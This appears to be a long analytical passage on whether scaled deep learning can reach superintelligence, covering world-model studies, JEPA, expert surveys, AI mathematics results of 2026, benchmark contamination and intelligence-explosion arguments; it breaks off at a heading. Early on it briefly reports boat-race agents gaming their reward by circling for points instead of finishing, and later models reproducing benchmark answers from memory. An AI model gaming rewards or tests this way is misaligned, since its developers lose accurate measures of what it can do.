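Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 70%, then at only 40% after its move and its opponent's reply. There is no reward yet, so with α at 0.1 and γ at 1 it lowers the earlier estimate to 0.70 + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.70), or 67%. The program can learn from every move without waiting for the end of the game. The brain's dopamine system appears to use much the same algorithm.

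AlphaZero, which mastered several games with one algorithm, is the best evidence for Silver's approach. But it learned each game separately, so training on chess did not help it play Go. It also needed tens of millions of practice games. Silver's approach removes the need for human data, but it does not necessarily make learning more efficient.

Outside games, it is often unclear what to reward. The rules of chess define a win, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for running a hospital well. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat race earned points for hitting targets along the course, and they learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing. A general learner would also need somewhere to practise. Practice in the real world is slow, and mistakes can do damage, while a learner gains useful skills from a simulation only if it resembles the real world.

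### Does a language model have a model of the world?

A **world model** is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which lets an agent predict the effects of its actions. Critics often argue that a network trained to predict text learns which words go together without learning about the things the words describe. Researchers have tested this with small artificial worlds, where they know exactly what a correct model would contain.

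*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The network learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers then trained a **probe**, a small separate network that predicts from the first network's internal activity whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe could reconstruct the board.

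The model might contain this information without ever using it, so the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different board. In at least some situations, the model changed its moves to match. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The model represents a piece as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, instead of black or white. Knowing this, researchers can read the board with a weighted sum of the model's activity and change its play by adding a suitable list of numbers to that activity.

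In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models of different designs. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board, so the ability is not specific to one network.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, warn that legal moves are weak evidence that a program has a model of the board. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

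Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models nearly always chose a legal turn, and usually found the shortest route. A model with an accurate map would treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, since the same onward journeys are possible after both, but these models often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' output, it contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The models' navigation also broke down when they were forced to take detours.

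For two years this was among the best evidence that language models lack coherent world models. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of the same taxi models and found an accurate map. For 99.4% of intersections, the model's internal representation gave exactly the right set of legal turns. When they edited the model's activity to "teleport" the taxi next to its destination, the model usually made the correct final turn. They also found a sort of compass that tracks the direction of the destination. Without this compass, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

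The model made mistakes because it stopped representing its position correctly. It represents about 4,500 intersections using only 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap, and activating one partly activates others. The signal for the true position is strong enough to prevent errors on ordinary journeys, but on unfamiliar ones it weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. The training journeys started about 9 moves from the destination, while those in one of the tests were typically 32 moves long or more. Forced detours had a similar effect and led to an illegal turn on about a quarter of rides. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference in one common type of failure, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 80%.

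So training on sequences of symbols can produce an accurate model of a small world, and the strange reconstructed map is not good evidence against this. But a model that fails on unusual journeys is still a poor navigator, even if its map is accurate, and a superintelligence would have to cope with unusual situations. Manhattan's street plan is also much simpler than the physical world, and it doesn't change during the test.

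A modest change in training may help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same taxi data but trained the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map reconstructed from its output was more accurate than a standard transformer's. Beckmann and colleagues' findings suggest that part of the improvement may come from keeping better track of position. The new network is still a transformer, so this refinement fits the incremental approach.

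### LeCun's alternative

LeCun would go further and stop predicting words or pixels altogether. A video of a car passing a tree contains thousands of moving leaves, and no system can predict exactly how each will move. A network that has to predict every pixel spends much of its effort on such details. LeCun's **joint embedding predictive architecture** (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. In simplified form, training reduces

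$$\big\|\,P(E(x)) - E(y)\,\big\|$$

where x is the part of the video that the system has seen and y is the part it has to predict. The encoder E turns each into a list of numbers, and the predictor P tries to work out the second list from the first. Because the system only has to predict the summary, E can leave out the leaves and keep the car.

If E gave the same numbers for every video, the predictions would be perfect but the system would have learned nothing, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this. To plan, the system must also predict the effects of its own actions. It can then simulate several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command, although it had not seen them before.

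LeCun thinks LLMs are useful, especially for writing code, but will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in November 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for his company, AMI Labs, to build systems with persistent memory that can reason and plan. He hopes to work with manufacturers, biomedical companies and robot makers, and eventually to build a "universal world model". He has not said when the first model will be ready.

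Other companies' world models still have severe limits. Google's Genie 3 generates a realistic scene that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compared today's general-purpose systems to GPT-2. Improving them will take far more data, so startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. LeCun argues specifically against scaling language models, and his own approach may need a lot of scaling too.

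### Forming new concepts

Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, doubts that an LLM can invent anything truly new. He compares an LLM to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has small holes. He thinks a trained LLM can only recombine what it has stored, while a human mind keeps revising a network of concepts, which is how our ancestors arrived at ideas such as numbers and entropy. He wants to build a form of **neurosymbolic AI** that joins a language model to a symbolic system, in which concepts are explicit objects that the system can add or rearrange after training.

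His company asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The company says the system succeeded, with a layered lattice based on a butterfly's wing. But scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, and when Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them. The example doesn't show that the idea was new or that the symbolic part of the system was necessary.

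It is hard to say what would count as a new concept. Mathematicians usually define new concepts in terms of old ones. A language model can do the same in its written reasoning, without changing its weights, and then use the new definition for the rest of the problem. AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with new algorithms, though Cao could reply that a new algorithm may use only old concepts. A stronger version of his worry is that the model will lose its new concept when the conversation ends, but this is again the problem of learning after training.

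In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that current approaches train large "feedforward circuits", which pass information once from input to output. He thinks these circuits need to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that the representations end up with gaps. In Go, for example, a group of connected stones can be any size. A short program can follow the connections in a loop until it runs out of stones, but a circuit without loops needs separate parts for each step. Russell thinks such gaps explain why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs.

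The objection applies best to a network that answers immediately. A language model that writes out its reasoning feeds each word back in as input, which gives it a kind of loop. It can also write and run a program. But it may still have gaps in what it has learned, because it has to recognise when a loop or a program would help.

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also wants to combine the two approaches. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, she describes a system in which a language model suggests an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. AI companies already do this in mathematics and programming, where automatic checkers score a model's answers during training. Cao's proposal is more radical because the symbolic system would help produce the ideas as well as test them.

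### How much each critic is claiming

Most of these alternatives are still deep learning:

| Proposal | Still deep learning? | Incremental? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: predict abstract states | Yes | Perhaps not, if it replaces predicting text; yes, if developers add it to existing models |
| Silver: learn from experience without human data | Yes | No |
| Sutton: keep learning during use | It can be | Only if existing training methods can do it |
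| Cao: join language models to symbolic systems | Partly | No |

The critics also differ in how much they rule out. Demis Hassabis makes the weakest claim, giving about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", which implies that new ideas are needed but doesn't specify them. LeCun says that scaling LLMs will not be enough, an opinion that Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (January 2026) described as "more or less consensus". Someone could agree with all three and still expect deep learning to produce superintelligence.

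An anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong went much further in *For the Record* (2023), whose full title includes the formula "DL ∩ ASI = ∅". In words, no deep-learning system will ever be an artificial superintelligence. The post contains two predictions:

- **Weak thesis:** deep learning will not be sufficient to create a superintelligence, even with future architectures.
- **Strong thesis:** the first superintelligence will not use deep learning as *any* of its components.

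The writer counts a system as deep learning if it has at least millions of parameters that start at random, are arranged in largely uniform layers and change by a simple rule such as backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the error). Superintelligence has to be obvious to everyone, for example because it has built a structure around a star to collect the star's energy. Even a few neural-network layers for processing images would refute the strong thesis, though AI-designed chips would not.

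The post gives no arguments, because the writer only wanted to put the predictions on record. The strong thesis is very hard to believe, because neural networks are already good at recognising images, and the designers of a superintelligence would need some reason not to use them even for that. One commenter gave the strong thesis less than a 15% chance. The weak thesis is more plausible, since a system like Cao's could turn out to be necessary. But the standard for superintelligence is so high that nothing AI has done so far could refute this thesis.

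Another commenter pointed out that human-level AI might be the more important threshold, because it could take over the research and build superintelligence. The first superintelligence could then be based on a new principle, even though deep learning had led to it.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, argues that even if a breakthrough is missing, it may not take long to find. The essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. The transformer was nine years old at the time, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years.

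This is a reason to doubt that needing a new paradigm means waiting a very long time. But the rule estimates when *some* big advance will arrive, and it may not be the one that is missing. If two or three are missing, the wait could be much longer. Companies are already looking for such advances. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

### What surveys of experts show

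The most widely quoted survey on scaling is in a report on the future of the field by AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI researchers. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America.

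Fortune (2025) cited the result in support of LeCun, but the question was broader than his claim. It covered all current AI approaches, although Live Science reported that it was about large language models. The question was also ambiguous because it mentioned only scaling up. A respondent who expected current methods to succeed after years of gradual refinement might still have answered "unlikely". The result is therefore good evidence that most respondents rejected scaling in the strict sense, but weaker evidence about their views on gradual refinement.

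The 76% may also reflect fewer people than it seems to, since respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. People who chose that topic may have been unusually interested in symbolic methods.

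Researchers have misjudged their own field before. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from around 2012 and 2013, when the deep-learning boom was just beginning. When asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 47.9% of respondents chose cognitive science and 39.6% chose artificial neural networks. Answers could also vary widely between groups. At a conference on AGI, 46% of respondents chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

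Later surveys are mostly about when human-level AI will arrive. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although a machine that could do every task better would seem able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that full automation also depends on businesses adopting the machines, but that a question's framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

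Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a system able to outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The question covered AGI built by any method, so an expert who expected a new paradigm and one who expected more scaling could give the same date.

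The same panel has underestimated short-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round, in which the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test. In the 2026 round, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

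## How scaled systems have performed against the predictions

Doubters and enthusiasts have both made forecasts about deep learning with specific dates, and many of those dates had passed by December 2026. The doubters underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, and several enthusiasts predicted general intelligence too soon.

### Forecasts that have come due

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, and that a model could get better at predicting words without gaining real comprehension. Two months later Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus gives his side of the dispute in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

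Deep learning kept improving, contrary to predictions that it would stall. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that only five years earlier, every AI system struggled with simple school word problems. By the time they wrote, AI was solving open problems in most areas of mathematics. But if de Freitas meant that developers only had to make models bigger, he was wrong too, because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

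Marcus's 2025 article makes more specific forecasts. He expected longer reasoning to help in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate and check huge amounts of data, but to work badly in the open-ended real world. That forecast has held up fairly well, although the gains in mathematics were far larger than his article would suggest. He also predicted a major correction in AI investment, "possibly soon". Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq twenty-one months later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

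Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored only 57% on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario that ends in superintelligence, included an early milestone on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario needed a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was 64% when the scenario came out and 75% that August, so models made about half the expected gain.

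Forecasts of time horizons were also too high. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI progressed faster than expected. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for what to expect from AI. Within months AI was solving famous research problems. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, came closer. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from December 2025, he predicted that AI would sweep through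 conjectures on a vast scale "in the next few years" and solve a few high-profile ones, which took ten months.

### The mathematics of 2026

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes the first of the year's major results. They then came faster:

- **May:** An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known problems in discrete geometry.
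- **July:** Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions.
- **August:** OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.
- **September:** OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.
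- **October:** OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.
- **November:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the average solution took about three hours' worth of computing. Leech and colleagues count 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete proof, checked by computer in Lean, accompanies 42% of them. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics.

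The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000, so the model failed to make progress on the vast majority. OpenAI has not released data on which problems those were, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so it is hard to work out what the model is bad at.

One of the manuscripts made the largest advance on the Riemann hypothesis in decades, and a full proof superseded it six weeks later. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. In the manuscript, OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8. The number of primes below x can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis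 lowers this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, the limit drops from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of an analogous statement in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

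The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day after its release. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the top of the file matched the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. This matters because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement is the intended one.

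djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put the year in perspective by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

djbinder's figures do not support some mathematicians' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by searching cleverly through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release (78 out of 372).

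### Rising test scores

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, in a paper of the same name, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable could use tools, so some of the gain came from those tools rather than from the model's own knowledge.

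Time horizons have also grown quickly. In August 2025 GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability. By May 2026 METR had measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, more than seven times as long. The horizon therefore doubled about every 100 days or faster, compared with about every 135 days in 2025 and 210 days historically by Greenblatt's estimates. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

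METR's tests then began to become too easy for the best models. METR (2026) had already noted in January that its updated set contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. In September, Ballerano explained in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (2026) that METR's tests no longer gave reliable figures beyond 16 hours, because the best models completed nearly all the long tasks available. Sixteen hours is therefore the limit of the test, and the models' true limit on such tasks could be much higher. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities METR measured were also getting harder to measure.

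### Reasons to distrust the scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that scores like these are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

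Some of the flawed tests rejected working solutions, which made models look worse than they were. The percentage applies only to problems a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark was broken. But the audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which made them look better than they were. If the 82 flawed problems cannot be solved fairly, a score above about 84% would suggest that a model had seen the answers.

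Researchers call this leakage **contamination**. Language models learn from text collected across the web, which includes test questions. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was. Knowing the subject would not help a model guess the wording of a particular wrong option. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances.

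SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, was meant to avoid contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

Developers can also raise a score without a leak. According to **Goodhart's law**, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will on average be almost 6 points above the versions' true level.

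### Why leaked answers cannot explain the proofs

A solved open problem is much better evidence of ability than an exam score, because a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. Mathematicians had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without finding one, so there was none in Claude's training data, and Lean accepts an argument only if every step follows.

The argument is weaker for obscure problems, because the answer may exist in a paper that few people have read. On Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that somebody had solved some of these years earlier. An AI that appears to solve such a problem may only have found the old solution. This explanation is implausible for the most-discussed problems in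 mathematics, because specialists would have known about a solution.

A model might also have had access to unpublished work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic who had worked on Navier–Stokes with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his work, but OpenAI denies this. Even if he was right, hundreds of other results would be unaffected.

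Models learn *techniques* from their training data. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick of his own that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Yuan Cao, who thinks language models can only recombine what they have stored, could count this as an example. But Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and mathematicians also make many discoveries by using old techniques in unexpected places.

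Goodhart's law is a better objection than contamination. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that someone had understood something new, but AI companies now use such problems to show off their models. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that this could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. When the Riemann proof came out, the Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people have since shortened the Lean code to 76,000 lines and begun to understand the argument. The proof is correct whether or not anyone understands it, but solving problems is only part of what mathematicians do.

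### Where the systems still fall short

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) gives an example from mathematics. An elliptic curve comes from an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions, such as x = 3 and y = 5, and drawing lines through known solutions produces new ones. The curve's **rank** is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a few special ones.

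Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. So far AI has made a human method more productive, but it has not settled the main question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Nobody knows the answer, and finding more examples cannot show that a limit exists.

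AI has more trouble with office work, where often no program can check the answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. On real research work, the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability were much shorter than extrapolations from METR's tests implied, and their length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. Naam attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. The gap is a good reason not to read a 16-hour time horizon as the ability to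 replace an employee for two days, but it does not show that progress on real work has stopped.

The need for experiments also limits progress in the sciences. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even if the attempt had succeeded, physicists would have needed physical evidence to choose between the new theory and other consistent ones, and better reasoning does not make particle accelerator experiments run faster.

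Driverless cars show that a system can be better than people on average and still fail badly in unusual situations. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). But on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Most human drivers would know to stop for a line of police cars across a road, even if they had never seen one.

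### How much came from scale

Larger pretraining runs cannot account for all of this progress. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's from a year earlier, yet scores had kept rising since. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster, perhaps by 50%, but neither change had produced a very large jump.

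Running the models for longer does not explain everything either. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, too little to pay for enormous teams of agents on every problem. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was an exception, because OpenAI used a different procedure for it. These estimates exclude training, which made the cheap search for solutions possible and may have cost vastly more.

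Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can divide the gains exactly between scale and method, because the companies have not published how much compute went into their unreleased models or what was new in the training. A fair comparison would require training one model with an old method and the new amount of compute, and another with a new method and the old amount. Better methods also multiply the effect of compute, so part of the gain comes from the two together.

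The systems behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are still language models working as agents, as Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* describes. Their developers added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools to deep learning rather than replacing it. The record is therefore strong evidence for the incremental approach but weak evidence for pure scaling. Marcus was right that pure scaling would not be enough, but the additions that mattered most were refinements of deep learning that companies were already using when he wrote in February 2025.

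Chalmers's idea of an extendible method left open whether a system that learns mainly from human examples would level off just below the best humans. The results also help answer this question, since in mathematics the systems did not level off there. A model can learn from a program that checks proofs as well as from human work, and the program works just as well on proofs that no human could have found.

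### Whether superhuman mathematics is superintelligence

AI has clearly passed the human level at solving open math problems. Before 2026, mathematicians solved fewer than one of the 100 most-discussed problems a year on average. Then 32 were solved in six months, a rate more than sixty times as high. Genewein and colleagues would require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. AI may be approaching even that standard in this one activity, though the world's mathematicians were never a coordinated team and some of the recent results came from people working with AI.

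Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI start-up, told Globes that mathematics had reached its "AlphaGo Zero moment", after the Go program that found moves no human would have played. Claude's proof of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation impressed him because it used mathematical tools he thought no human would have chosen. But AlphaGo Zero was far better than any human at Go and could do nothing else, so the comparison also suggests that superhuman skill in mathematics may not extend to other fields.

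Language models can do many more kinds of tasks than a Go program, but their abilities are still uneven. Even among the best models, the ranking depends on the subject. Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but lower in software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks Astra can be called AGI, although Ballerano reports that he also called the concept "grey" and even "spiritual". OpenAI's 2018 charter used a clearer test, whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Astra is unlikely to pass that test, because it does not meet one research institute's standard for its own employees.

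AI has shown much less ability to come up with new mathematical questions than to solve problems it is given. People gave OpenAI's model its 4,000 problems. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets hospital scanners build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors first had to think to ask whether this was possible, and the mathematician who wrote the article doubts that a current AI would have done so.

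Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. The systems of late 2026 greatly exceed humans in parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science, but not in running a project, directing an experiment or driving past a police roadblock.

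## Whether AI can do the research that scaling leaves undone

Much of AI research consists of mathematics and programming, where AI is now strongest. So even if scaling alone can't produce superintelligence, it might lead there indirectly, by producing a system that discovers the missing idea. For example, a language model that cannot learn on the job might invent a way for its successor to do so.

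### Good's argument and the step it depends on

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" start an "intelligence explosion", after which people would never need to invent anything else. In Chalmers's version of the reasoning, a machine smarter than people can design smarter machines than people can. If people designed that machine, it can therefore design one smarter than itself, and the same goes for the next.

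In his formal version, AI₁ is the first machine that is smarter than both humans and its own creator, and δ is the difference between it and its creator:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If any machine AIₙ in the series exists, then absent defeaters it will create AIₙ₊₁, which is smarter than AIₙ by at least δ.
3. If the series continues without end, it will reach superintelligence.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be superintelligence.

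The first premise is true by definition. The third holds if δ is a ratio. For example, if superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10% smarter than its creator, 49 steps from human level are enough to reach it.

The second premise is the doubtful one. It relies on what Chalmers calls the **proportionality thesis**, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because smarter systems are not always better designers. It could also fail because of diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying all the gains together gives

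$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

so the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point, however many machines it contains.

Each gain in this example is half the one before. If each gain were instead 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the gains would shrink more slowly and there would be no ceiling, but intelligence would take about 620 generations to double. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, over the few dozen steps that lead to superintelligence.

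A blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) raises the same doubt about Good's word "unquestionably". Extra computing brings diminishing returns in chess, and according to the post, it is very plausible that the same is true of designing machines. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional only to its logarithm, it would grow over time T like T log T, barely faster than linearly.

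The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how long each generation takes. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) finds that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always took at least a month, ten years would allow at most 120 generations. With a 10% gain in each, 120 generations would still multiply intelligence about 90,000 times.

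Chalmers allows the argument to be about a single ability, such as programming, but that version also needs a link between that ability and the others people care about. An explosion in programming ability would produce better scientists only if better programmers can build better scientists. Tests of today's systems should therefore measure their ability to do AI research itself.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

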